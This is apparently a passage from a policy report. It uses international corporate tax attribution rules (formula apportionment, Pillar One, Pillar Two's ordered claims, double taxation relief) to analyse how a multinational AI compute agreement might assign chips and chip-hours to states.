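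That creates a gap when the customer's state cannot tax the seller. For example, a 1959 federal law bars a state from taxing a company's income if the company does nothing there except solicit orders for goods. Under UDITPA's throwback rule, such sales count instead in the state the company ships from. But under the Multistate Tax Commission's *Model Compact Article IV. Division of Income* (2015), a company counts as taxable in another state whenever that state has the power to tax it, even if it does not. So if the customer's state could tax the seller but has no corporate income tax, the throwback rule does not apply, and that part of the profit goes untaxed as what tax lawyers call "nowhere income".

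In the example, if D had no right to tax the provider, $100 million would go untaxed under equal weights. A throwback rule would assign the sale to H, where the machines are, and raise H's share to 70%. Some states instead use a throwout rule, which removes the sale from the calculation. The provider has no other sales, so property and payroll would each count for half, and H would get 55% and P 45%.

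A compute agreement would need a similar rule for customers in countries that have not joined. If it counted compute by customer and D was not a member, the whole cluster would go uncounted. Throwing the compute back to the host state, H, would be an easy fix because H's inspectors can find the chips.

### Whether companies move, and which countries gain

Economists have used the states' changes of formula to test whether companies respond. In *Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing* (2000), Goolsbee and Maydew found that cutting the payroll weight from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment by about 1% in the average state, largely at the expense of other states. Clausing, in *The U.S. State Experience Under Formulary Apportionment* (2016), used later data and found little evidence that jobs or investment responded to the formulas. This may be because the advantage shrank as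 more states made the same change.

The incentive looks modest for a data centre. The property factor alone gives H a third of the group's profit, or $100 million. If H taxed profit at 25% and a neighbour taxed it at 5%, putting the chips in the neighbour would save $20 million a year. That is 2.5% of the yearly cost of the chips, and a difference in electricity prices or construction time could easily outweigh it. The saving might still decide between two otherwise similar sites.

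In *An Assessment of Global Formula Apportionment* (2019), the International Monetary Fund economists de Mooij, Liu and Prihardini estimated that if countries divided multinational profit by formula, low-tax investment hubs would lose a great deal of revenue, much as L does in the example. Developing countries would do best if the formula gave a large weight to the number of employees, because their share of the world's workers is larger than their share of its wages or sales.

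Suppose the $50 million payroll in H pays 1,000 people and the $450 million in P pays 1,500. H has 10% of the payroll but 40% of the staff. Replacing payroll with headcount would raise H's share of the profit from 37% to 47%.

### The European Union's attempts

The European Commission proposed a Common Consolidated Corporate Tax Base (CCCTB) in 2011 and relaunched it in 2016. It would have combined a group's profit across the EU and divided it among member states using a formula that gave equal weight to sales, labour and tangible assets, with labour split evenly between payroll and headcount. The proposal never got the unanimous agreement of member governments that EU tax laws require. The Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025) explains that the 2016 proposals had been on hold because of the global talks on Pillar One and Pillar Two, and that the Commission withdrew them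 after proposing a replacement in September 2023.

The replacement, Business in Europe: Framework for Income Taxation (BEFIT), would give large groups common rules for calculating profit and pool their companies' results, but it would not divide the pool by formula at first. During a transition period, each company would receive a share of the pool based on its average taxable result in the previous three years. International Tax Review's *BEFIT* describes a possible permanent formula after 2035, based on factors such as sales, staff and tangible assets.

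BEFIT's transition rule would preserve much of the profit shifting that formulas are supposed to end. If the example group were European and had charged the higher rent of $1 billion for three years, its leasing company would have earned $200 million of the group's $300 million profit each year, and the rule would assign two thirds of the pool to L.

Governments have shown little interest even in this version. IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation, thought agreement would be difficult to reach and noted that BEFIT was not a key focus for the Council in 2025. The European Parliament, which has only an advisory role here, adopted amendments in November 2025. The Commission reserved its position on them in its *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026). The Council of the EU's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026), approved on June 12, covers tobacco, value-added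 tax and talks with Norway but does not mention BEFIT.

The idea is still being proposed in other forms. *EU Parliament Draft Calls for Harmonized, Bloc-Wide Tax Base* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports a draft opinion that would attach a single consolidated tax base to EU Inc., an optional set of company rules. But in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on November 4, the Commission proposed withdrawing draft laws that had not won enough support. Bonini counts 18 of them, including one on energy taxation, in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026). BEFIT's future is uncertain, and three years after the proposal no member state was applying it.

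### Prices inside the group and deals outside it

The main attraction of a formula is that nobody has to price transactions within a group. Under a formula, the disputes over what Amazon's and Facebook's foreign affiliates should have paid for technology would not have arisen in that form. Hiring ten managers in L would not help the example group either, because they would add only $5 million to a payroll of about $500 million.

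Despite the states' experience, a paper by the US Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis, reproduced in Tax Notes' *OTA Paper Considers States' Experience Regarding Formula Apportionment*, called it premature to abandon the arm's length standard for a global formula. American states share a currency, federal courts and a federal definition of taxable income that most of them start from. Countries do not share these, so they could disagree about the total to be divided. In the first year of the example cluster, a country that spreads the cost of chips over five years would calculate a group profit of $300 million, while one that lets companies deduct the whole cost at once would calculate a loss of $2.9 billion.

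Countries would also have to agree on the weights. H would argue for property, P for payroll and D for sales. If each applied the single factor that suited it best, as the *Moorman* decision more or less allows American states to do, they would claim 100%, 90% and 100% of the profit, or 290% in total.

Even if states agree on the weights, a formula covers only companies within the group, so the group can change the result by dealing through outsiders. Suppose the provider sells its capacity to an independent reseller in a low-tax country for $1.58 billion, and the reseller sells it to the developer in D for $1.6 billion. Under a sales-only formula, the provider's remaining $280 million of profit would be assigned to the reseller's country instead of D, unless the rule located sales by the final customer. If the provider stopped leasing chips and bought computing services from an independent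 operator, the chips would no longer count in its property factor. H could tax the operator's profit but would lose much of its claim to the provider's.

### Dividing chips by formula

The formula is much less useful for dividing chips than for dividing profit. If the example cluster had 100,000 accelerators, equal weights would assign about 36,700 to H, 30,000 to P and 33,300 to D. These shares add up to the total, but they do not correspond to particular machines. H's inspectors would find all 100,000 in one building, but P could not inspect its 30,000 or switch them off.

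P could still reduce its total without changing the hardware. If the provider moved its staff from P to H, P's share would fall from 30% to zero and H's would rise to 67%. If H instead cut power to the hardware, all three states would lose the use of compute that the ledger assigned to them, which is odd for a system meant to make each government responsible for its own compute.

If each government could choose its own formula under a cap, some compute would go uncounted instead of being counted twice. For example, H could count by sales while P and D count by property, and none of the three would report any of the cluster.

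Dividing a cluster by formula can also keep it from triggering a threshold, such as the 16 H100s in one of the draft agreements. Equal weights would divide a cluster of 40 H100s into about 15 for H, 12 for P and 13 for D, and none of the three would exceed the limit. An agreement would have to test the whole cluster against the threshold before dividing it.

A formula based only on sales would avoid fractions in this example, because it would count the whole cluster towards D. But revenue is a poor measure of use. If one customer paid $1.2 billion and another paid $400 million for the same number of chip-hours, perhaps because the first bought faster support, the formula would assign three quarters of the compute to the first customer's country. A formula based on chip-hours would assign half to each customer's country. Shares based on chip-hours would be reasonable for dividing the cost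 of an inspectorate, or for recording how much computing each country's developers used in a year.

Combining a group before counting its chips is more useful than the formula itself. A rule modelled on the unitary business would add together the chips of affiliates that run one operation, wherever they are. It would cover the five affiliates with 15 H100s each even if they were in different countries, which the permanent establishment rule against splitting would not do. It would still miss five unrelated providers that rented to one developer.

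## Assigning profit to the customer's state: Pillar One

Amount A, the main part of Pillar One, would also divide profit by a formula. Like the American states' sales factor, the formula would assign profit to the places where a group's customers are, but it would apply to only part of the group's profit. The existing rules on permanent establishments and transfer pricing would still govern the rest.

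A 2020 OECD plan covered businesses that sell to consumers and automated digital services, including cloud computing. In 2021 governments replaced these categories with tests of size and profitability. The OECD published the resulting treaty text, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, in October 2023.

### From a group's profit to a country's share

The convention covers groups with yearly revenue above €20 billion and a pre-tax profit of more than 10% of revenue. A group that was outside the rules in the previous two years must also have passed the profit test in two of the previous four years and on average over five, so one exceptional year is not enough. If a group as a whole fails the tests but a segment reported in its accounts would pass them alone, the rules apply to that segment. The usual example was Amazon's cloud business, which has much higher margins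 than its retail business. The convention excludes mining and oil extraction, regulated financial services, defence revenue and businesses that operate independently within one country.

For the groups it covers, the calculation is:

Amount A = 25% × (group profit − 10% of group revenue)

Country's share = Amount A × revenue from the country / group revenue

A country qualifies if the group earns at least €1 million there in the year. The threshold falls to €250,000 for countries with a gross domestic product below €40 billion.

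The example group earns only $1.6 billion, so Amount A would not apply to it. It would apply to a cloud group with revenue of €80 billion and profit of €20 billion. Ten percent of that group's revenue is €8 billion, so its excess profit is €12 billion. A quarter of the excess, €3 billion, would be divided among the states where its customers are. If a tenth of the group's revenue comes from customers in D, D may tax €300 million of profit. At a 25% rate, D would collect €75 million, even if the group had no employees there.

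Every €100 of local revenue therefore gives a country €3.75 of profit to tax, so a small economy that just reached the €250,000 threshold could tax only €9,375 of profit. Revenue from countries below the threshold stays in the denominator, so the other countries do not receive the shares of those below it.

D may already tax some of the same excess profit through a local subsidiary. The convention corrects for this if the group's profit in D is at least €50 million. Suppose the profit in D is €1 billion, and the group's depreciation and payroll are €40 billion worldwide and €3 billion in D. Ten percent of worldwide revenue equals a 20% return on the €40 billion, so the convention treats 20% of €3 billion, or €600 million, as D's normal profit. (It would use 3% of local revenue if that were higher.) The remaining €400 million is excess profit. The convention subtracts 35% of this, or €140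 million, from D's share of Amount A, which falls from €300 million to €160 million. It normally subtracts 25% for lower-income countries.

The rate jumps to 90% where the group has little depreciation and payroll relative to its revenue, as it would in a country where it mainly sells. D is exactly at the limit in this example. If the group cut its depreciation and payroll in D by €100 million, to €2.9 billion, and still earned €1 billion there, the deduction would be €378 million and D would get no Amount A, losing its right to tax €160 million.

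Amount A reallocates profit that other states already tax, so some of those states have to give relief from double taxation. The obligation falls first on the states where the group's profit is highest relative to its depreciation and payroll.

### Finding where revenue comes from

Most of these figures come from a group's accounts, but the revenue from each country often does not, because accounts record which company made a sale and the customer may be somewhere else. The convention therefore has detailed sourcing rules. A group sorts its revenue into categories according to the substance of each transaction, and the category determines which country counts:

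| Revenue from | Country it counts towards |
|---|---|
| Finished goods | Where the final customer receives them |
| Components | Where the final customer receives the finished product |
| Online advertising | Where the viewer is |
| Online marketplaces for goods and digital services | Half where the buyer is, half where the seller is |
| Leasing equipment | Where the equipment is |
| Any service without its own rule | Where the customer uses it |

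The group then needs evidence, which the convention calls a reliable indicator. Information qualifies if the group already relies on it for commercial or legal purposes, if an outside party collected it for its own purposes and confirms it, or if two of the indicators listed in the convention agree. A group can also ask the member states to approve another indicator in advance.

If the group has taken reasonable steps and found no reliable indicator, it may use an allocation key, a formula based on economic statistics, for certain categories of revenue. The key for many services divides revenue in proportion to gross domestic product. Before applying a key, the group excludes countries where it could not plausibly have earned the revenue. The OECD's *Pillar One* (2022), an earlier draft of the rules, explains that some revenue is impossible to trace and that a last-resort rule ensures none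 is left unallocated. For an initial period, groups may use the keys without looking for better evidence.

The 2020 plan ranked the indicators and required companies to explain why they had used a lower-ranked one, according to Mondaq's *OECD's Pillar One Blueprint Revenue Sourcing Rules*. The 2022 draft dropped the ranking and let companies choose any indicator on the list, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2022).

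Companies still objected. Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, considered it impractical to locate each item on an invoice separately, and complained that companies would have to ask customers for information solely to comply with the rules. The International Chamber of Commerce (2022) also complained about new reporting obligations and thought the rules departed from existing business processes. Factsheets that the OECD (2023) published with the convention confirm that companies may group transactions. Records kept for legal purposes count as reliable, so companies could probably also use the customer locations they collect for value-added tax.

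Online advertising has the most direct rule. A company can locate the viewer from a user profile, or from the location or IP (network) address of the viewer's device. If an advertiser pays one price for a worldwide campaign, the 2022 draft divides the revenue among states in proportion to their number of viewers. Suppose 60% of the viewers are in D and 40% are in another state, E. D gets 60% of the revenue, or 75% if the advertiser pays twice as much for each viewer in D.

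### Where the developer uses the cluster

The factsheets mention cloud computing among the covered services, but the convention has no separate rule for it, so a cloud payment is presumably assigned to the country where the customer uses the service. The convention lists evidence of the place of use but doesn't define "use", and that definition matters a great deal for a rented cluster.

Suppose the developer is established in D but 40% of its engineers work in E. If compute counts as used where the company is established, the whole cluster is assigned to D. Dividing it by where the engineers work gives D 60% and E 40%. Dividing it by where the end users of the developer's models are gives D 30% and the rest of the world 70%.

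The convention fairly clearly does not assign the provider's revenue to the end users' states. It disregards the direct customer only when that customer buys a service solely to resell it, not when the service is an input to a different one. The developer uses the cluster to train and run a model, so the compute is an input. If a reseller bought the capacity and sold it unchanged to the developer, the revenue would be assigned to the developer's state. This resale rule stops the provider from assigning its profit to an independent reseller's low-tax country, as a simple sales formula would have allowed.

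Choosing between the place where the company is established and the place where its staff work is harder. For an ordinary customer, the listed evidence is the billing address, the user profile and the dialling code of its phone number, which all tend to show where the company is established. A separate list applies to any customer that pays a group more than €100 million a year, or more than €20 million if it is one of the group's 200 largest customers. This list consists of what the customer reports about where it uses the service, and the place named in the contract or other commercial documents. It omits the billing address, presumably because a multinational may buy centrally for offices in many countries. The developer pays $1.6 billion, so this second list would apply, and the provider would depend mainly on what the developer told it.

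If the developer told it nothing, the fallback would be an allocation key based on headcount, which suggests the drafters thought of use as something employees do. The key uses official statistics on all large multinationals headquartered in D, rather than the developer's own headcount. If those companies employed 60% of their workers in D, D would get 60% of the revenue, even if all the developer's engineers worked there.

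A provider has several kinds of evidence it could use:

| Evidence | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Where the paying company is | A purchasing affiliate may be in another country |
| IP addresses of logins | Where people or programs connect from | Users can disguise them, and a long training run needs few logins |
| Customer declaration or contract | Where the customer says it uses the capacity | The customer influences the wording |
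| Location of the customer's engineers | Where people direct the work | The provider has to ask the customer |

Developers' declarations of where they use a service are likely to be more honest for tax than under a compute cap. The provider's group pays the Amount A tax, so the developer has little reason to lie. Under a cap, a developer in a country close to its limit would have a strong reason to name a different country.

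The distinction between a service and a lease matters here too. If the developer leased the machines and ran them itself, the revenue would count towards H, where the chips are, instead of D. The convention treats leased equipment in international waters as being where the customer is, so it can assign those machines to a state, whereas a count by site would find no host state for them.

### Why no state has signed

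The convention was not open for signature when the OECD published it, as EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023) noted, and it still is not. Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* names Brazil, Colombia and India as the countries with unresolved objections.

Most of the objections in the convention's footnotes concern the adjustment for profit that a market state already taxes. The three countries oppose the 90% deduction and the treatment of withholding taxes, which a state collects from payments to foreign companies. The convention would convert these taxes into an amount of profit and count it against the state's share of Amount A. India also objects to a rule that prevents members from withdrawing for the first five years. The convention allows no reservations, so members cannot opt out of individual clauses. Negotiators would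 have to change the text or persuade the three countries to drop their objections.

The larger obstacle was the United States. The convention needs ratification by 30 states that together have at least 600 points. Each state's points roughly reflect how many of the covered groups are headquartered there. The United States has 486 points and all other countries together have 513, so the convention cannot take effect without US ratification. That normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which was unlikely even under the administration that negotiated the deal. On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared in a memorandum that his predecessor's commitments on the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress enacted them.

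Other countries could agree to lower the threshold, but they would gain less from a treaty without the United States. The convention reduces a market state's claim when a non-member that has a tax treaty with that state would otherwise have to give relief. If 70% of the relief for the €80 billion group fell to such a non-member, D could tax €90 million instead of €300 million.

If a compute agreement had a similar condition, the attribution rule would determine which states had a veto. Suppose the agreement required ratification by states with 60% of the world's compute. Counting chips by owner would give the United States a veto, since five American companies own 71% of the total. Counting them by site and performance would too, since the American share is then about 75%. Counting cloud regions by site would not, because only a fifth of those with accelerators are in the United States. Governments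 would therefore argue about the counting rule before any counting began.

The OECD is still working on the subject. The G7 has asked for a progress report by the end of 2026, and in October 2026 the OECD received a mandate to prepare a work plan on taxing the digital economy. Several countries have kept their digital services taxes, which the convention would have required them to drop.

### The UN's alternatives

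The UN's 2021 model article on automated digital services, which include cloud computing, is a simpler rule. *Tax consequences of the digitalized economy* (2021), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), presented the draft as Article 12B. UN DESA (2023) defines the services as those provided over an electronic network that need "minimal human involvement from the service provider".

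Article 12B has no €20 billion threshold and applies regardless of where the customer uses the service. Like royalties under the UN Model, the income generally arises in the state where the payer is resident, which is D in the example. That state taxes the gross payment at a rate the two treaty partners negotiate, and the committee suggested 3% or 4%. At 3%, D would collect $48 million a year from the developer's $1.6 billion payment.

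A provider can instead choose to pay tax on a notional profit, equal to 30% of its profit margin multiplied by its revenue from the country. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, in *First to finish*, notes that this can reduce the tax but does not calculate a genuinely local profit, and compares it to Pillar One. The example group's margin is 18.75%, so its notional profit would be $90 million, and a 20% tax would raise $18 million. But the article has no effect between two countries until they put it in their treaty with each other.

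Many states are also negotiating a tax treaty at the UN. It would consist of a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other on tax disputes (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. In September, Fabricius (2026) reported in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* that they were about halfway through and had formal drafts of all three agreements.

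The drafts have not settled the main disagreement. *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (Africa Confidential, 2026) reports that the August session in New York moved on to line-by-line drafting but left open how to divide taxing rights and what authority the OECD will have. The next session, the sixth according to *Tax Justice in Nairobi* (Tax Justice Network, 2026), was under way in Nairobi in early December. States there disagreed over whether a country should be able to tax a foreign company that has no physical presence in it. The United States left the talks in February 2025, so even a successful protocol might not bind the home state of the largest cloud providers.

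### Counting compute where the customer uses it

Assigning compute to the renter's state would fix the main weakness of counting by site, because the developer's training run would count towards D's total wherever the chips were. It would also assign the compute to a state that can regulate the developer directly.

Assigning compute to the end users' states would work much worse for a cap. Only 30% of the users are in D, so D could let its developer run a cluster more than three times as large as its cap and still report a total within the limit. The other users' governments would have to report the remaining 70%, even though they had no control over the training. Counting by users makes more sense for measuring how much AI each population uses. A developer could then divide the chip-hours spent on answering queries by the location of users' devices, much as companies do for advertising.

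A rule based on revenue would also miss compute that companies use themselves. Amount A counts only revenue from outside the group, and a company earns none by training a model on its own chips. It might sell access to the model a year later, or never. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to companies that also develop models, so this gap could be very large. An agreement would have to count chip-hours directly and treat the owner's own AI division as a customer. It would also need to drop the 10% profit test, since a developer that loses money can use as much compute as a profitable one.

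Even a count of chip-hours would depend heavily on the provider's records. Authorities in D can ask the developer what it rented, but the provider's logs and invoices are in P or H. Comparing the developer's records with the provider's would be the best check, but the states would have to exchange them. If P refused, D would have little more than the developer's own account.

The convention's approach to auditing could help with ordinary cases. Under the 2022 draft, tax authorities would examine the system a company uses to locate its revenue, and the company would not have to keep or hand over information on every transaction. Compute inspectors could similarly approve a provider's method of assigning chip-hours and then test a sample, but they could not tolerate the same errors. The convention lets a group assign minor transactions to the same places as the larger ones they depend on, for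 up to 5% of its revenue. For a provider with a million accelerators running all year, 5% is 438 million chip-hours, enough for 18 training runs that each use 10,000 chips for 100 days. Inspectors would therefore need complete records of large jobs, even if they accepted less for small ones.

Allocation keys would be the worst part of Pillar One to borrow. Sharing out revenue from unlocated customers in proportion to gross domestic product does little harm, because each country just gets a slightly wrong amount of tax. If chip-hours from unidentified customers were shared out this way, nearly two hundred countries would each have a little added to their totals, and the customer that used the chips would stay hidden. It would be better to count those chip-hours towards the host state until the provider identified the customer. The host state would then have a reason to demand the records,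 and it could cut off the provider's electricity if it did not get them.

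## The global minimum tax and its order of fallback claims

Unlike Amount A, Pillar Two needs no treaty. Each government passes its own law based on common model rules, and dozens have done so. The countries that negotiated the rules don't have to adopt them, but have agreed to let others apply them, including the order in which states may claim the tax. Because of that order, states can tax a profit at 15% without first agreeing which state the profit belongs to.

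### From the effective rate to the top-up

The rules cover multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. They would therefore cover the example group. The model rules, published in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), require a group to make the following calculation for each state where it has companies or permanent establishments:

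Effective rate = income taxes on the profit in the state / profit in the state

Top-up rate = 15% − effective rate

Top-up tax = top-up rate × (profit in the state − exclusion for real activity) − domestic top-up tax

The profit figures come from the group's financial accounts, with some adjustments. The OECD's *The Pillar Two Rules in a Nutshell* explains that using these accounts gives all states a common base, which a global formula for dividing profit would lack. A group combines the profits and taxes of its companies within each state, but it cannot use high taxes in one state to make up for low taxes in another.

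Suppose the leasing company in L charges the higher rent of $1 billion, so it earns $200 million a year. L does not tax this profit, so the company's effective tax rate is zero. The company has no staff and its chips are in another state, so it gets no exclusion for real activity. The top-up is 15% of $200 million, or $30 million. The rules require the rent to be at arm's length but otherwise leave the profit in L and tax it there.

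### Three claims on the same $30 million

L has the first claim because the low-taxed profit is there. It can collect the $30 million through a domestic top-up tax, which the formula subtracts before any other state calculates its claim.

If L has no such tax, the claim passes to P, the state of the group's ultimate parent. P collects the $30 million from the parent under the income inclusion rule. If P has not adopted this rule, but the parent owns the leasing company through a holding company in another state, that state can apply the rule instead.

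The last claim belongs to the other states where the group operates, under the undertaxed profits rule. They can refuse the group's local companies a tax deduction, or make a similar adjustment, until those companies have paid the missing tax. The model rules divide it among the states that have adopted this last rule:

State's share = 50% × (staff in the state / staff in all such states) + 50% × (tangible assets in the state / tangible assets in all such states)

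Suppose H and D have both adopted the rule. The provider's establishment in H has 1,000 staff and owns $60 million of buildings and equipment, and a small subsidiary in D has 250 staff and $40 million of equipment. H has 80% of the staff and 60% of the assets, so its share is the average of the two, 70%.

| Which states have adopted the rules | Who collects the $30 million |
|---|---|
| L has a domestic top-up tax | L |
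| L has none, but P taxes the parent | P |
| Neither L nor P acts, but H and D do | H $21 million, D $9 million |
| Only H acts | H |

The formula counts only the states that take part, so their shares always add up to 100%, and even a single participating state can claim the whole amount, as the bottom two rows show. The American states' formulas don't guarantee that the whole amount will be claimed.

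The order is less attractive for H. L comes first even though it has no machines and H has all of them. Even in the last stage, the formula as worded seems to count assets by where the group company that holds them is located, so the $4 billion of chips do not add to H's share. If they did, its share would be about 90%.

The last claim is also the most controversial. VanderWolk (2022), in *The UTPR is inconsistent with the nexus requirement of tax treaties*, objects that the rule requires no economic connection between the companies that pay and the foreign affiliate that earned the profit. In the example, the subsidiary in D could have to pay $9 million because of a lease between L and P in which it has no part. The OECD defends the rule on the grounds that companies with staff and assets are the most likely to be able to pay, and that the rule is only a backstop.

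The fallback claims may also work best when states rarely have to use them. If L does nothing, the group still owes the $30 million, but to another state. L can therefore gain revenue by adopting a domestic top-up tax without raising the group's total tax bill. The group also has less reason to shift profit to L, because with a 15% minimum, moving the $200 million there from P saves $10 million a year instead of $40 million.

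### The exclusion for staff and machines

Before calculating the top-up, a group deducts from its profit in a state 5% of its payroll and 5% of the book value of its tangible assets there. Both percentages start higher and fall to 5% over ten years. The deduction is meant to let states still use low taxes to attract real activity, with the minimum tax applying mainly to profit above a modest return on that activity.

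If a company in H owned the chips and employed the operating staff, the exclusion would be 5% of $4.05 billion, or about $202 million. If the company earned $200 million there, it could pay no tax without triggering a top-up.

That figure assumes the chips are still worth what they cost. The rules use the average of their book value at the start and end of the year, and the chips lose value quickly. If the group writes them off evenly over five years, the exclusion falls from $182.5 million in the first year to $22.5 million in the fifth. Over the five years, the untaxed company in H would owe about $73 million in top-up tax, compared with $150 million for a company with the same profits in L. The exclusion therefore favours countries that keep attracting new data centres.

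Since January 2026, governments have had another way to do this. A group can count certain tax incentives as taxes paid, as long as they are generally available and depend on spending or physical output. The usual limit is 5.5% of payroll or depreciation, whichever is larger. For the company in H, which has $800 million in depreciation, the limit is $44 million a year. If H taxed the $200 million profit at 20% and then cancelled the bill with a $40 million credit for investment in data centres, the company would pay nothing, but its effective rate under the minimum tax rules would still be 20%.

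### Chips with an owner in another state

The exclusion depends on both who holds title to an asset and where the asset is. An asset counts only if it is in the same state as the company or establishment that claims it, so the leasing company in L gets no exclusion for chips in H. The 2021 rules also do not count property that a company holds to lease out.

A lessee can count its right to use assets located in its own state, so the provider's establishment in H might be able to claim an exclusion for the chips. But the establishment earns only about $5 million under the cost-plus method, so most of the exclusion would go unused. To use more of it, the group would have to book more of its profit in the same state as the chips.

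According to OECD Pillars' *Substance Based Income Exclusion*, a page on a specialist tax website, an asset that moves in and out of the owner's state counts in full if it spends more than half its time there. Otherwise the owner can claim only a proportionate share, so an aircraft that spends five months of the year in the state counts for five twelfths.

Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Almost Done on Mobile Asset Guidance for Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that in May an OECD official described more detailed guidance on "non-local" assets as largely final. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, which lists its published guidance, still had no entry for it in October. The main difficulty is with assets such as aircraft. Accelerators usually stay in one building, so a majority-of-time rule would nearly always give the same answer for them as a count by site.

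### How many states apply the rules

The OECD counted 37 jurisdictions that applied a parent-level or domestic top-up tax from the 2024 fiscal year, according to OECD Pillars' *The OECD's May 2026 Pillar Two Guidance*. The number has since risen. EY's *OECD releases common understanding on GIR central filing* (2026) lists Kenya, Kuwait and Oman among the jurisdictions whose domestic top-up taxes qualify from January 2025. Saudi Arabia plans to introduce a domestic top-up tax in 2027.

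Multinationals have used several of the adopting jurisdictions to lower their taxes. The Bahamas has had a qualifying domestic top-up tax since 2024, and RegFollower's list of 16 jurisdictions, from an August 2025 update, includes Jersey, the Isle of Man, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. One would expect this if low-tax states preferred to collect the money themselves.

There is much less evidence on how much revenue the tax raises or how far it has reduced profit shifting. Groups that use the calendar year had until June 30, 2026 to file their first information returns, which cover 2024. The authorities that receive those returns have another six months to share them, so many governments are only now getting the data.

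### What the United States obtained

On January 5, 2026, the 147 members of the negotiating group agreed to a "side-by-side" package, published in full in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). Under the package, a multinational group can choose to be exempt from the second and third claims if its ultimate parent is in a state whose own tax system meets certain conditions. The United States was the only state on the approved list at the time, according to EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026). American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

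The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so if P is the United States, L can still collect the $30 million. If L has no such tax, H and D can no longer collect the money, and whether anyone does depends on American law. A foreign group cannot obtain the exemption by setting up an American subsidiary, because eligibility depends on where the group's parent is located.

To qualify, a state needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% based on financial accounts, and a broad tax on the profits of its companies' foreign subsidiaries. There must also be no material risk that its groups pay less than 15% on their foreign profits. This last test applies to foreign profits collectively, while Pillar Two ordinarily applies the minimum to each state separately. Suppose an American group earns $200 million untaxed in L and $800 million taxed at 20% elsewhere.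 Its average foreign rate is 16%, which is above the minimum, but under the ordinary rules there would still be a $30 million shortfall in L.

The other members had several reasons to accept this. The package implemented a June 2025 G7 deal, which was made on the ground that American law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The United States had also threatened to retaliate against foreign taxes on its companies. In return, the other members got a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes would come first, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. The OECD (2026) presented this as protecting every state's first claim to tax income that arises within its borders, particularly for developing countries.

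Governments are now writing the exemption into national law. OECD Pillars' *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) records that Sweden's parliament approved it on November 25 and that the lower houses in Germany and the Netherlands passed bills earlier that month.

The members also promised to complete a review by 2029. They will check whether exempt groups have gained a competitive advantage, whether companies have moved their headquarters to benefit, and whether profits have grown in low-tax states without a domestic top-up tax. They have committed to act on any substantial risk they find, but the package does not specify how, and the exemption does not expire if they fail to agree. The exemption would probably be hard to reverse. Other states can apply for the same status in 2027 or 2028, so more governments may have an exemption to defend by the time the review ends.

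### An ordered list for compute

Members of a compute agreement could likewise put H, P and D in order and require each state to count whatever the states before it had not, without settling which of them the example cluster belongs to. For a count of chips, H would come first because inspectors can find the chips there, P would come second because it can demand records from the provider, and D would come last. For a count of chip-hours, the order could start with D, where the developer is, and fall back to H.

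The subtraction in the top-up formula would also be useful. If H reported 60,000 of the cluster's 100,000 accelerators, P would count only the other 40,000, so none would be counted twice. The division by staff and assets would be less useful, because it would assign parts of a cluster to states that might have no way to inspect or control it. VanderWolk's objection is stronger here than for tax. A subsidiary in D can pay a bill for something that happened in L, but having the provider's sales office in D would not enable D's government to switch off a cluster. Each state on the list should have some authority over the machines, the operator or the developer.

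The incentives are a bigger problem. L adopts a top-up tax because P would otherwise collect the money, but under a cap, H would be glad to let P count the cluster. If H had a cap of 150,000 accelerators and already hosted 100,000, it could accept the new cluster, decline to count it and still report that it was within its limit.

The agreement would therefore have to make counting compulsory for members and use the fallback only when a state was outside the agreement or had failed to report properly. P would have a reason to press H to comply, because clusters that P's companies built in an unreliable state would count against P's allowance. P could refuse to let the provider build there. The pressure would come from the second state on the list, whereas in tax it comes mostly from the first state's interest in revenue.

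The American exemption suggests how such a list might fail. Suppose P is the United States and persuades the other members that its domestic controls are equivalent to theirs, so that they may count clusters run by American groups only on their own territory. If H is a member, this changes little, because H still counts the cluster. If H is not a member, D may not count the cluster either, and it is left out of the agreement's totals unless American law covers it. The same concession would do far more damage to a list that began with the operator's headquarters, which is a good reason to give the host state the first claim to count chips.

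Members should also require an exempt state to show that its own rules cover every cluster above the threshold, not just that they are equivalent on average. Extra tax paid in one country can offset a shortfall in another when only the group's total bill matters, but perfect records for twenty clusters do not make up for one that nobody has reported.

Even that would not help much if the United States stayed out altogether, because it would be the first, second and third state on the list for many of the largest clusters.

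## When two states claim the same item: double taxation relief and mutual agreement

The minimum tax ranks the claiming states in a fixed order, but most international tax law does not. Two states can each have a lawful claim to the same profit, and a treaty then has to require one state to yield or officials from both to negotiate.

Double taxation takes two forms, which need different remedies. It is juridical when two states tax one company on the same profit. For example, H taxes the provider on what its establishment there earns, and P, where the provider is resident, taxes its worldwide income. Double taxation is economic when two states tax two companies on the same profit. If P decides that the provider paid its leasing affiliate in L too much rent, P taxes the provider on the excess, which L has already taxed as the affiliate's income.

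### Exemption and credit

The OECD Model offers two methods of relieving juridical double taxation, and both apply automatically. Under the exemption method, the residence state does not tax profit that the treaty allows the other state to tax. Under the credit method, the residence state taxes the profit but subtracts the foreign tax, up to the amount of its own tax on the same profit.

Suppose the provider's establishment in H earns $5 million and P's tax rate is 20%. What P collects then depends on the method and on H's rate:

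| H's rate | H collects ($ million) | P collects under exemption | P collects under credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

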